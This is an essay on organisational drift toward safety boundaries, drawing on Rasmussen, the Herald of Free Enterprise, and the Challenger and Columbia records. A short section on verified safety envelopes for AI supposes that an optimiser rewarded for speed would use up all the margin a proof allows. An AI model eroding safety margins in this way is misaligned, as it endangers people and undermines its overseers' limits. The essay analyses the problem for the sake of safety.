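# Drift toward the boundary of safe operation through locally acceptable changes

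## How accepted changes carry a system toward its safety boundary

In the study of accidents, drift is the gradual movement of a system toward the boundary of safe operation through changes that each look acceptable at the time. The boundary separates safe ways of running the system from those in which people may lose control of it and harm may follow. Its true position is often unknown. Drift can occur without a serious mistake, and sometimes without a broken rule, so looking for someone to blame is a poor way to find it. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave the idea its standard form in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), where he described the movement as migration. Researchers have since applied it to aviation, shipping and hospitals. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because some researchers propose running AI systems only within limits that have been mathematically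 proven safe.

### The Zeebrugge ferry

On 6 March 1987, the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car decks and the ship capsized, killing 193 people, according to the British government's accident page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*. Barry Sheen, the judge who led the inquiry, said three crew members shared responsibility and found a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the company's management, according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line’s ‘Sloppiness’*.

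Rasmussen instead drew the accident as a tree of causes with roots in six areas: vessel design, harbour design, cargo management, passenger management, traffic scheduling and vessel operation. The shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier, truck companies routinely carried excess loads, and passenger management let passenger numbers exceed the limit. Together, these choices impaired the ship's stability. On another branch, operations management transferred the Herald to Zeebrugge, where the berth's design changed the docking procedure. Time pressure and the company's standing orders shaped how the crew worked and which shortcuts they relied on. People in each area were trying to save money or time in their own work, and none of them could see the combined effect.

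The two readings differ on whether a more careful company would have been safe under the same commercial pressure. If sloppiness sank the ship, it would have been. Rasmussen's account implies that replacing the careless people leaves the pressure in place, and another mistake triggers the accident later. The details in *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, by the ship insurer UK P&I Club, fit his account fairly well. The captain did not confirm that the ship was ready to leave, but he was using the system that every earlier captain of the ferry had used and the company's senior captain had approved. The standing orders did not mention opening or closing the doors. The company's ferries had already left port with bow or stern doors open at least five times.

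Management had learned of some of those five sailings, however, and word of them did not reach the captains of other ferries. So it is too strong to say that nobody could have foreseen any trouble. Someone ashore had part of the relevant information, although the company had not yet lost a ship this way.

Rasmussen extends his reading to the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, arguing that court reports show a systematic migration under cost pressure in each case rather than a coincidence of independent failures. This evidence is only suggestive, because the cases were selected for having ended badly, and the sample omits firms that cut costs just as hard and never had an accident. Rasmussen warns that after any accident it is easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice; it is probably about as easy to find someone who was saving money.

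### A map of possible ways of working

Any job leaves people some choice over the order, timing and means of their work, even when the goals are fixed and the instructions written. Civil servants can strike by working to rule, and Rasmussen notes that even nuclear plant operators modify their instructions. His model represents these choices as a space in which each point is a way of working that would get the job done. Three boundaries enclose the space. Past the first, the firm fails economically. Past the second, the workload is more than the staff will accept. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, which in hazardous work is the boundary of safe operation.

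The blog essay *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) points out that Rasmussen's space describes the work that people do. A point in it is something like "grease the part every 300 hours" or "start the operation before a bed is free". It does not represent a physical state of the system, such as its temperature or speed.

Two steady pressures, or gradients, act on every point on the map. Management supplies a cost gradient, which pushes work away from economic failure, and workers find an effort gradient for themselves, which pushes it away from overload. Together, the two gradients push work toward the remaining side of the map, the safety boundary.

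Local conditions also change from day to day, so people vary what they do. Rasmussen compares these variations to Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules in a gas. The variations have no preferred direction on their own, but the gradients turn them into a search in which people try things and keep the ones that save money or trouble. He writes that the very likely result is a systematic migration toward the boundary, and that an accident may follow if the crossing is irreversible.

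He gives no equations, but a biased random walk shows why the people involved would not notice the drift. Suppose each change shifts the way of working by a random, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of one unit, and the gradients add an average push of 0.1 units toward the boundary. A single change then has about a 54% chance of moving the system toward the boundary, so a reviewer looking at that change alone could not distinguish it from chance and would find nothing to object to. After *n* changes, the push has contributed 0.1*n* units, while the random part has a standard deviation of only √*n*. After 400 changes, the push totals 40 units and the standard deviation is 20, so the probability that the system is closer to the boundary than when it began is about 98%.

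People can also tell when they are nearing the economic and workload boundaries, because losses show in the accounts and overwork shows by the end of the shift. They get no such warning near the safety boundary. In *Why we need new accident models*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2004) describes the result as a feedback imbalance, in which an early arrival is measurable at once but it is hard to say how much the crew reduced the safety margin to achieve it. A safe landing also makes the crew's decision look safe.

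Organisations do push back. Safety campaigns and instruction create what Rasmussen calls a counter-gradient. In his diagram this produces a perceived boundary, the line that people treat as the limit, which lies some way short of the true one. The gap between the two is the margin for error. It lasts only as long as somebody keeps up the pressure, and he expects the struggle for a good safety culture never to end. Nor does he think that a wider margin settles the matter, since people adapt to use it up. He points to radar and to anti-lock car brakes as examples. If a redesign also makes the final loss of control more abrupt, the "improvement" can leave the system less safe than before. (His own preferred remedy is to make the boundary itself explicit and visible.)

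### Why layered defences hide the movement

Designers of hazardous systems usually use several safeguards, so that an accident requires all of them to fail. This strategy, called defence in depth, works, but it also conceals drift. When someone disables or neglects one safeguard, nothing goes wrong because the others still hold, so neither that person nor their supervisor sees any sign of danger.

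Removing a safeguard can greatly increase risk without changing the accident record. If three safeguards each fail independently once in 100 demands, all three fail together once in a million. Removing one raises that rate to once in 10,000, a hundredfold increase in risk. Yet a crew that meets the hazard 1,000 times after the change still has about a 90% chance of having no accident, in which case its record looks the same as that of a crew with all three safeguards.

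The weak point of that calculation is its assumption that the layers of defence fail independently. Rasmussen observes that the people who maintain them work in different departments but are very likely all under the same competitive stress, so a lean year can weaken every layer at once. He concludes that when cost pressure dominates, the defences are likely to degenerate systematically over time, until only a trigger is needed for an accident. He bases this on what accident investigations often conclude and gives no measured rates of decay.

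A second effect is harder to manage. With layered defences, the safe limit for one person depends on what other people have done to their own defences. A docking routine that was tolerable on a lightly loaded ship with plenty of stability in reserve might not be tolerable on a heavier one, and the crew of the Herald had no part in most of the decisions that determined their ship's load and stability. A team can therefore get closer to the boundary without changing how it works, so an inspector who correctly finds that it works exactly as it did last year may still be wrong about its safety.

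### The limit that moves when nothing goes wrong

Only an accident gives unambiguous information about where the accident boundary lies. Until then, organisations steer by what Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, called the marginal boundary, the limit of what the organisation accepts. Knowingly crossing it violates the organisation's norms, and people who discover that they have crossed it by mistake hurry to get back. When staff speak of a near miss, they often mean that operations crossed the marginal boundary but not the accident boundary.

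The marginal boundary can move. The gradients push people to test it, which Cook and Rasmussen call "flirting with the margin". Usually no accident follows, and people take the uneventful crossing as a reason to think the old boundary was too strict. The organisation then shifts the boundary outward a little, and normal work moves into the area that used to be off limits. A painful and well-publicised accident brings the boundary sharply back in, but it creeps outward again during long periods without accidents. A good safety record therefore becomes a cause of danger, because the longer it lasts, the further the boundary may have moved.

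The 2005 paper treats the line as the product of social and technical processes in the organisation. Cook (2015), in *A Brief Look at Going Solid and the Dynamics of Safety*, identifies it with the rules, policies and regulations. The difference matters to anyone who has to guard the line, because a norm can shift without anyone signing anything, while somebody has to amend a rule, which leaves a trace.

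Cook and Rasmussen's hospital cases show this creep. At one hospital, surgical teams routinely began operations expecting an intensive-care bed to come free, instead of waiting until one was. Once, the patient in the bed got worse, and the team called off the operation with the next patient already under anaesthetic. In another case, at a large American hospital, a patient at the end of surgery could not go to the recovery room because it was full. One of the patients there needed an intensive-care bed, but the patient in that bed, who was fit for an ordinary ward, could not move because the ward bed still held a man who was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him. The hospital ran in this state for about five weeks.

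The phrase "going solid" comes from nuclear slang for a boiler that has filled completely with water and suddenly becomes hard to control. When a relative is late to collect a patient, a hospital with spare beds can absorb the delay, but in a full hospital it holds up an operating theatre. On the map, a full hospital moves in larger steps, so a small disturbance can carry it over the margin and possibly over the accident boundary beyond.

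A manager therefore needs to know both how far the system is from the boundary and how far one move can carry it. Cook and Rasmussen place some of the safest organisations, such as commercial airlines and nuclear operators, quite close to the margin. These organisations keep their movements small, hold the marginal boundary relatively fixed, and share an accurate idea of where they are. But the diagram has no units, and in 2005 Cook and Rasmussen found little or no work that tried to locate a real organisation's operating point or track it over time.

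Morrison and Wears simulated this account in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a 2017 conference paper that appeared in a journal in 2021. They used system dynamics, a method that represents an organisation as accumulating quantities joined by feedback loops. They assumed a safety system under pressure to improve its performance, with forces that make the boundary of acceptable performance itself drift. In a variety of scenarios, the simulated organisation ended up operating close to the margin, at very high risk of catastrophic failure, as Rasmussen and others had described. The simulation is a useful check on the logic because it shows that the forces named in the verbal account can produce the behaviour it describes. It cannot show that real organisations contain those forces at the strength required, because the modellers built them into the simulation.

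### Related names for drift

People often use three other common terms in this literature as if they meant the same thing. Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term, from her study of the Space Shuttle Challenger, for how people come to accept a departure from expected performance as normal after it causes no disaster. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* (2024) describes its everyday form in health care, where staff may report thin staffing or failing equipment, no patient comes to harm, and the poor practice becomes routine. Practical drift is Scott Snook's term for the slow separation of daily practice from written procedure. The Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* summarises it as local units adapting the rules to their own circumstances and departing from the central design. Drift into failure is Dekker's phrase for the slow, incremental movement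 of a whole operation toward the edge of its safety envelope. Scarcity and competition drive this movement, and the complexity of the organisations involved obscures it.

Vaughan's term, "normalization of deviance", describes a change in judgement in which people stop seeing something as a warning. Snook's "practical drift" describes the gap between written procedures and how the work is done. Dekker's "drift into failure" also covers cases in which the written procedures change, and his main example shows why this distinction matters in practice.

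Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after the threads wore out on a jackscrew assembly in its tail. When the manufacturer launched the original aircraft type in the mid-1960s, it recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1985 the interval was 700 hours. It rose to 1,000 hours in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 it became eight months with no limit on hours, which for this airline meant about 2,550 hours. Each step after 1985 lengthened the interval by no more than 60%, but together they made it more than three and a half times as long. Committees of regulators, manufacturers and operators worked on the maintenance standards throughout, and the airline's schedule matched the approved documents.

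Dekker stresses that the people involved were doing normal work, and he writes that nobody violated a rule when the interval between wear inspections was also extended. But the recovered jackscrew showed no evidence of adequate lubrication at the last scheduled service, and it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. The official lubrication interval had already been greatly extended, and the actual interval may have been longer still. Checking practice against procedure would catch only work that exceeded the official interval, not the extension of the interval itself.

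### A limit held by proof

The limits described so far depend on people's habits, judgement and rules. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a firmer kind for AI. They argue that testing alone cannot establish that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers may miss the failure that matters. They want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee made from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The world model has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and where feasible it should err on the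 side of caution.

A verified envelope is the set of states or actions that such a proof has shown to meet the specification, given the world model. For example, a warehouse vehicle might be required never to come within one metre of a person standing in its path. If it travels at speed *v*, reacts in time *t* and brakes with deceleration *a*, it must be at least *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + 1 metres from the person. At 4 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 4 metres per second squared, this distance is 5 metres. Every combination of speed and distance that meets this requirement is inside the envelope, and software can refuse any command that would take the vehicle outside it.

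Enforcing a safety envelope in software removes at least one of the mechanisms described above. The inequality stays the same after a thousand days without incident, and the software prevents the vehicle from eroding the margin. The envelope also has a written limit that people can inspect, which the crew of the Herald did not have.

But the edge of the envelope is only a calculation of where the boundary of safe operation lies, and it holds only while the world model is accurate. Suppose that dust builds up on the warehouse floor until braking falls to 2 metres per second squared. The vehicle now needs 7 metres. At 5 metres it is still inside the verified envelope but outside the safe region, and its records show perfect compliance. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create novel situations, and they mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous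 vehicles once they are used to them. They raise that example against safety claims that rest on test mileage, but a proof would have the same weakness if its world model described how drivers behaved before they changed.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) argues that technical choices about the model or algorithm alone cannot make an AI system safe, because safety also depends on the people and institutions around it. He draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that accidents often occur when the controller's model of a process no longer matches the process. People have to write the specification, keep the world model up to date and decide when a new version needs a new proof. They do these jobs under budgets and deadlines, with some freedom in how they do them, and each point on Rasmussen's map represents one way of doing a job of this kind.

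The vehicle is also pushed toward the limit, because an optimiser rewarded for speed can get more reward by using all the room the proof allows. Does a verified envelope stop drift, or does drift continue up to the envelope's edge and in the work of the people who maintain it?

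## Recognising drift in the records of Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two Space Shuttles to faults that its engineers had known about for years. A leaking joint in a booster rocket destroyed Challenger on 28 January 1986. A piece of insulating foam struck Columbia during launch on 16 January 2003, and the damage proved fatal when the orbiter re-entered the atmosphere. Before each flight, NASA held formal reviews at which managers were supposed to address known problems and justify flying with them. The papers from those reviews show how the marginal boundary, the limit of what the organisation accepted, moved outward over years without an accident.

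### The damage to the booster seals

Each of the shuttle's two boosters consisted of steel segments stacked end to end. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each "field joint" between segments, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. Another pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither NASA nor the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings. But gas sometimes ate into the rubber, which engineers called erosion, or leaked past a ring that had not yet sealed, which they called blow-by.

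Heat or gas reached at least one O-ring on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last, including nine of the final ten. The flights below show how the response changed.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How managers treated it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Erosion of 0.053 inches in a field joint's primary ring, the deepest in any field joint before the accident | Did not discuss it at the next flight's reviews |
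| STS 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in one field joint and one nozzle joint | Approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion" |
| STS 51-C, January 1985 | Erosion and blow-by in two field joints, and the first heat damage to a backup ring, after the coldest launch so far (53°F) | Called it an "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy" |
| STS 51-B, April 1985 | A nozzle joint's primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; the backup had lost 0.032 inches | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |
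| STS 61-A, October 1985 | Erosion in a nozzle joint and blow-by in two field joints | Did not mention it at the top-level review for the next flight |

After flight 41-B, Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had still sealed. Managers accepted this difference of about 5% as a safety margin. The working limit had changed from no contact with hot gas to erosion of up to 0.090 inches, although the joint was no stronger.

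A ring in the nozzle joint on flight 51-B lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre, explained that the maximum applied only to a ring that sealed, and this one never had. Managers blamed a weak leak test, which technicians would run at higher pressure in future. The explanation was coherent, but Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, argued that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the field joints was suspect too.

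The leak test may have made the damage worse. Technicians forced air between the rings to check the seal, and over time they raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch so that putty could not mask a faulty ring. The higher pressure also opened holes in the putty, through which hot gas could later reach the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in a field joint, but more than half did after the pressure there rose to 200. For nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the pressure increased. NASA had also switched to a different putty in 1983, so the test may not explain the whole rise. Witnesses from both organisations said they knew of the connection, but they kept the stronger test because it gave better assurance that each ring could seal. A reviewer who looked only at that change could reasonably have approved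 it.

Managers also kept relying on a backup seal that they had officially stopped counting on. In December 1982, Marshall reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle, because the joint flexed under pressure, which might make the backup ring lose contact. NASA's rules required redundancy, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Yet "redundancy" was one of the two reasons for accepting the damage on flight 51-C almost two years later. Managers testified that they expected the backup to work except when the parts fitted together unusually badly, but neither the classification nor the waiver included that condition. For the same top-level review in 1985, staff cut an 18-page analysis to a single chart and left out its finding that cold made blow-by more likely.

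### Vaughan's cycle

Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), describes a sequence that NASA and Thiokol repeated for years. A signal of danger appeared, and an official act acknowledged it. Engineers reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The response to flight 41-B follows these steps closely:

1. Engineers found erosion in two joints in February 1984.
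2. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall entered the erosion in its tracking system.
3. Engineers compared the predicted maximum of 0.090 inches with the 0.095 inches at which a ring had still sealed.
4. On 30 March, headquarters approved the next flight with the possibility of more erosion.
5. The shuttle flew on 6 April and came back with more damage to its seals.

Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that a launch constraint required managers to check whether the latest observation was "within our experience base". But once they had accepted a level of damage, it became part of that base. A test of this kind gets looser each time managers use it to accept slightly worse damage, even if everyone applies it honestly.

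Vaughan's most important claim for auditors is that the launch decision was a mistake, not misconduct, and that people reached it by following the rules. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the 'Normalization of Deviance'* (Hond, 2025) reports that NASA had a clear decision-making structure and consistently followed it. Engineers could not observe the O-rings in flight, so they inspected them afterwards and made fixes, which seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. If this account is right, an inspector who looks only for violations would find little.

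The claim is mostly right, but the paperwork was less orderly than it suggests. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the programme level above them. Mulloy waived the constraint on six consecutive flights before Challenger's last. The Rogers Commission found that the senior officials responsible for the launch knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problem while its engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, explained, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, and managers later testified that this entry was an error.

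A waiver is a permitted way to set a requirement aside, so the managers who signed one followed procedure while departing from the safety standard. An auditor therefore needs to count the waivers as well as check that someone signed them.

### The burden of proof on the eve of the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted about 26°F for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed, and in a teleconference that evening the company advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. Its management then reversed the recommendation, although the engineers still opposed the launch. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle project manager, testified that he had decided not to report the concern to his superiors. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

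Hond writes that the engineers lacked enough data to persuade the managers that flying was unsafe. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), who apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the engineers should not have been asked to do this. In their view, schedule pressure had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers originally had to establish that a flight was safe, but by 1986 those who urged caution had to prove that it was not.

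The reversal mattered because there was so little evidence about cold launches. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol engineer, said they were "way below" both their database and the conditions for which they had qualified the motor. The lack of evidence was a sufficient reason to wait under the original burden of proof, but it weakened the case for waiting once the burden was reversed.

Even the engineers who objected to the launch had partly accepted the earlier damage. Their proposed limit of 53°F was the temperature of flight 51-C, which had suffered the worst blow-by in any field joint, with hot gas getting past two primary O-rings. Roger Boisjoly, who argued hardest against launching, testified that he had been comfortable flying under normal circumstances, meaning within the existing database, which included 51-C.

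### What the temperature records could have shown

During the discussions that night, managers compared temperatures only among damaged flights. The seven flights with damaged field joints had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. A fair comparison also needed the undamaged flights. When the Rogers Commission included them, all four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

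This is unlikely to be chance. One of the 20 warmer flights lost its boosters at sea, so engineers could inspect the boosters from only 23 flights, and they found damage on seven. If temperature made no difference, the probability that all four of the coldest flights would be among those seven is 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4%.

In a fuller analysis, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) fitted logistic regressions to the 23 launches. These regressions have the form ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bT*, where *p* is the probability of damage, *T* is the temperature, and *a* and *b* are chosen to best fit the record. They found strong evidence that temperature affected the probability of damage. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature at which Challenger flew, and that waiting until it was 60°F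 would have reduced it to about 2%.

The 13% estimate should be treated cautiously because it extends the curve 22 degrees below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. The managers didn't need an exact figure to make their decision, however, because they could wait for a warmer day. They also had reason to consider temperature before the launch, since Thiokol had tested how well the rings sprang back after compression and reported the results to Marshall in August 1985. At 100°F a ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

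### How foam became a maintenance issue

A layer of foam kept ice from forming on the shuttle's external tank, which held very cold fuel. Some of the orbiter's heat-shield tiles were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them, and NASA's original requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the orbiter. Yet debris damaged the orbiter on every flight, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Foam came off on 65 (82%) of the 79 missions for which images exist.

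Some of the largest pieces of foam shed by the tank came from the left bipod ramp, a piece of foam shaped by hand at one of the points where the tank attached to the orbiter. The ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 missions with images good enough to tell, or about 10%. NASA's earlier count was low partly because it had not looked for these losses, and it noticed two of the seven only when the board asked it to go through the images again.

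NASA initially classified foam loss as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which it had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. After the first known loss of bipod foam in 1983, managers closed the anomaly because workers had repaired the orbiter's tiles, though the closing papers did not mention fixing the foam. By the end of 1990, managers were describing foam damage as a "turnaround" issue, meaning that it affected the work needed between flights. In 1992, a flight that lost bipod foam also had the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office closed the matter as an "accepted flight risk", while another wrote that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue".

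Those two phrases mean different things. An accepted risk is a danger that people believe they understand and have decided to tolerate, while the other phrase implies that there is no danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers came to confuse them. By 1993 they were also closing foam anomalies as "in-family", or within previous experience. Mulloy had applied the same test to the O-rings, and it loosened over time because each anomaly that was accepted became part of the experience used to judge the next.

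A much clearer warning came in 1988, when debris from a booster knocked a tile off the orbiter Atlantis and left 707 marks on its surface. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander said the heat of re-entry might have burned through without it. Mission controllers had told that crew to inspect the damage in orbit. When foam hit Columbia 14 years later, managers declined to have the crew inspect the orbiter or to request images of it from orbit.

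The last warning came in October 2002, two flights before Columbia's. A piece of bipod foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off and gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photographic analysts recommended classifying it as an In-Flight Anomaly, as the agency had done with every other bipod loss it knew about. Managers classified it as an "action" instead, which did not have to be resolved before the next launch. They scheduled that launch for 10 November and the foam report for 5 December, then postponed the report until after Columbia's planned return.

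At the review for the November flight, the tank's project manager argued that it was "safe to fly with no new concerns". Two of the reasons were that the ramp's design and manufacture had not changed, which was false. A third, that foam loss was no more or less likely than on previous flights, was meant to reassure but was equally a reason to expect another loss.

NASA's headquarters safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the same area would not shed foam. It used only the 61 flights since the last bipod loss it knew of before October, which excluded three earlier losses. It also treated both ramps alike, although nobody had ever seen the right one shed foam. One loss in 61 flights with two ramps each is one in 122, or 0.8%, which would explain the estimate. NASA knew of four losses from the left ramp at the time, and dividing those by the number of flights with usable images gives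 a rate of nearly 6%. At the later corrected rate of 10%, the chance of at least one more loss in the next two flights was 19%, compared with about 2% using NASA's figure.

The board also found strong pressure to meet a launch date. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and headquarters distributed a screensaver that counted down to that day. This was an unusually visible example of Rasmussen's cost gradient. Delaying the November flight because of the foam would have threatened the date, and the board thought the schedule appeared to have influenced the decision.

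### How little a run of successes proves

One reason for flying in November was that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. A record like this gives a statistical upper bound on the risk. If every flight has the same independent probability *p* of losing the shuttle, the chance of *n* flights without a loss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

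The shuttle flew 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight. That record gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 12% on the loss rate per flight, so it was compatible with losing one shuttle in every nine flights. The 87 successful flights between the two accidents, taken alone, give a bound of about 3.4%, or one loss in 29 flights. By the time Columbia was lost, the shuttle had failed on two of its 113 flights, a rate of about 1.8%. A vehicle with that failure rate has a 65% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, so the early success was not good evidence that the shuttle was much safer than it turned out to be.

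The formula also assumes that flights are alike, but a launch at 31°F was not like the earlier ones. Most of the useful information was in the inspection results, because a count of losses is zero both for a flight with undamaged seals and for one on which a primary ring never sealed.

Inspection results help only while people still report them as problems. Dillon, Rogers, Madsen and Tinsley (2013) mapped the anomalies that NASA reported on shuttle missions before and after each accident. The early missions had far more reports than the later ones that led up to the accidents, according to *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023). Dillon and colleagues thought that people had probably stopped regarding some events as anomalies, because a near miss seemed less of a threat the more often it passed without serious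 harm. Successful repairs would also reduce the number of reports, so the count alone cannot show which explanation is right. Dillon and colleagues' explanation is plausible for foam, at least, because the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that shedding had stayed fairly constant over the shuttle's lifetime.

### Evidence from other industries

Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases for work on the normalisation of deviance or of risk in hazardous industries, and kept 33 studies after excluding those that dealt only with the shuttle. Fourteen were about health care, nine were about energy and process industries such as oil and chemicals, and the other ten covered fields including rail, aviation and firefighting. The reviewers grouped what the studies described into seven components: production pressure, the design of procedures and workplaces, leadership, culture, growing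 tolerance of risk, a lack of bad consequences, and the organisation's response to early warnings.

Some of the examples closely resemble the shuttle cases. On certain rail journeys, drivers routinely pass one cautionary signal after another without reaching a clear one, so they no longer learn much from a caution. Some clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before the patient has fully woken from anaesthesia, which gets the operating theatre ready sooner. The review's findings also differed by industry. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 health care studies, but growing tolerance of risk appeared in only three, compared with eight of the nine studies in energy and process industries.

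The review is weaker evidence than Barkett and colleagues suggest when they cite it as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector examined. The reviewers searched for papers that used the term, so they were bound to find people applying it. Of the 33 papers, 13 are conceptual, and most of the others examine accidents, incidents or malpractice claims. The review therefore shows that specialists in many industries find the idea useful for explaining failures, but it has too few cases in which people deviated and nothing went wrong to show how often accepted deviations lead to an accident.

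### Signs to look for in the files

No single sign below proves that a system is drifting. Engineers sometimes relax a limit because they have learned that it was too strict, and such a change can be a useful adaptation. In that case, though, the files should contain a new test or analysis that supports it. These signs are reasons to ask for that evidence:

- People describe the same fault in milder terms than before, although nobody has fixed it or shown it to be harmless.
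- A limit has moved to accommodate damage that the original design did not allow at all.
- The case for continuing rests on earlier successes, or on a new event being within past experience.
- Managers renew a waiver repeatedly, or set the deadline for an investigation after the next use of the system.
- One document relies on a safeguard that another document has already written off.
- Warnings or conditions disappear as staff shorten a report for more senior readers.
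- Reports of anomalies decline while inspections keep finding as much damage as before.
- Those who want to stop have to prove danger, while those who want to continue no longer have to prove safety.

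## Telling harmful drift from useful adaptation

A supervisor who finds that staff no longer follow a written procedure can enforce it or change it, and either choice can be a mistake. The staff may have found a better way to work, or they may be using up a safety margin that nobody has measured. Safety researchers disagree about which to expect, partly because they disagree about why people depart from procedures.

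### Why shortcuts usually work

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel explains such departures by the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People can rarely be both quick and careful, so they give up care until they meet the target when output matters most, and give up speed when safety matters most. AeroSafety World's *Push and Pull* (2009), a review of Hollnagel's book on the subject, lists some rules of thumb people use to make this trade-off. An everyday one is that somebody else will check the work later. For example, an office worker might send a colleague a draft without rereading it. This normally works, but it fails if the colleague assumes the writer has already checked the draft.

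*The ETTO Principle* (Hollnagel, 2013) describes how air traffic controllers at Frankfurt shorten their transmissions. A standard clearance to an arriving aircraft takes about 4.7 seconds to say. Controllers cut it to about 3 seconds by dropping words such as "identified" and "cleared", even though they add a local greeting. Each arrival needs about 14 transmissions, and more than 50 aircraft arrive in a busy hour. If every transmission took 4.7 seconds, controllers would be talking for nearly 55 minutes of that hour, not counting the time pilots need to repeat instructions back. At 3 seconds each, they would need 35 minutes.

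Hollnagel also retells a 1931 case in which a circular-saw operator pushed boards past the blade with his fingers instead of the stick provided. He had done this about 20 times a day for three months, or more than 1,500 times, before he lost his thumb. His record was weak evidence that the practice was safe. By the 3/*n* bound used above for shuttle flights, the risk after 1,500 harmless cuts could still have been as high as one in 500 per cut, or an average of one injury every 25 working days.

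Baxter notes in *Resilience Engineering* that a machine makes this kind of trade-off only if the trade-off is built into its software. This is less reassuring for AI systems that learn from rewards, because training can produce a shortcut that no programmer wrote.

### The case against suppressing variation

Resilience engineering is the study of how systems keep working through disturbances and surprises. One paper in the field, *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), contrasts Safety-I, which tries to ensure that as few things as possible go wrong, with Safety-II, which tries to ensure that as many as possible go right. It argues that instructions cannot cover every condition, so people constantly adjust their work to fit the circumstances. These adjustments usually succeed and occasionally fail, but people make them in the same way in both cases. If a job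 fails once in 10,000 times, a manager who suppresses variation to prevent that failure also interferes with whatever made the other 9,999 attempts succeed. Staff who may no longer adjust their work are also less able to cope with situations the instructions do not cover.

Rasmussen's remark that civil servants strike by "working-according-to-rules" supports part of this argument. Such a strike would be useless as a threat if following every rule were the best way to work. Rasmussen explains that instructions often cover one task in isolation, while the worker has several under way at once. The number of rules adds to the difficulty. Hollnagel cites a finding that emergency surgery on a broken hip involves about 75 clinical guidelines and policies.

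But a work-to-rule shows only that strict compliance reduces output, not that the usual departures from the rules make anyone safer, since slow work can be safe. The argument is stronger for hospitals and control rooms, where delay is dangerous.

### What the critics say

Leveson (2020) objects in *Safety III* that Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. They identify hazards in advance and try to design them out, rather than simply waiting for accidents and then looking for causes.

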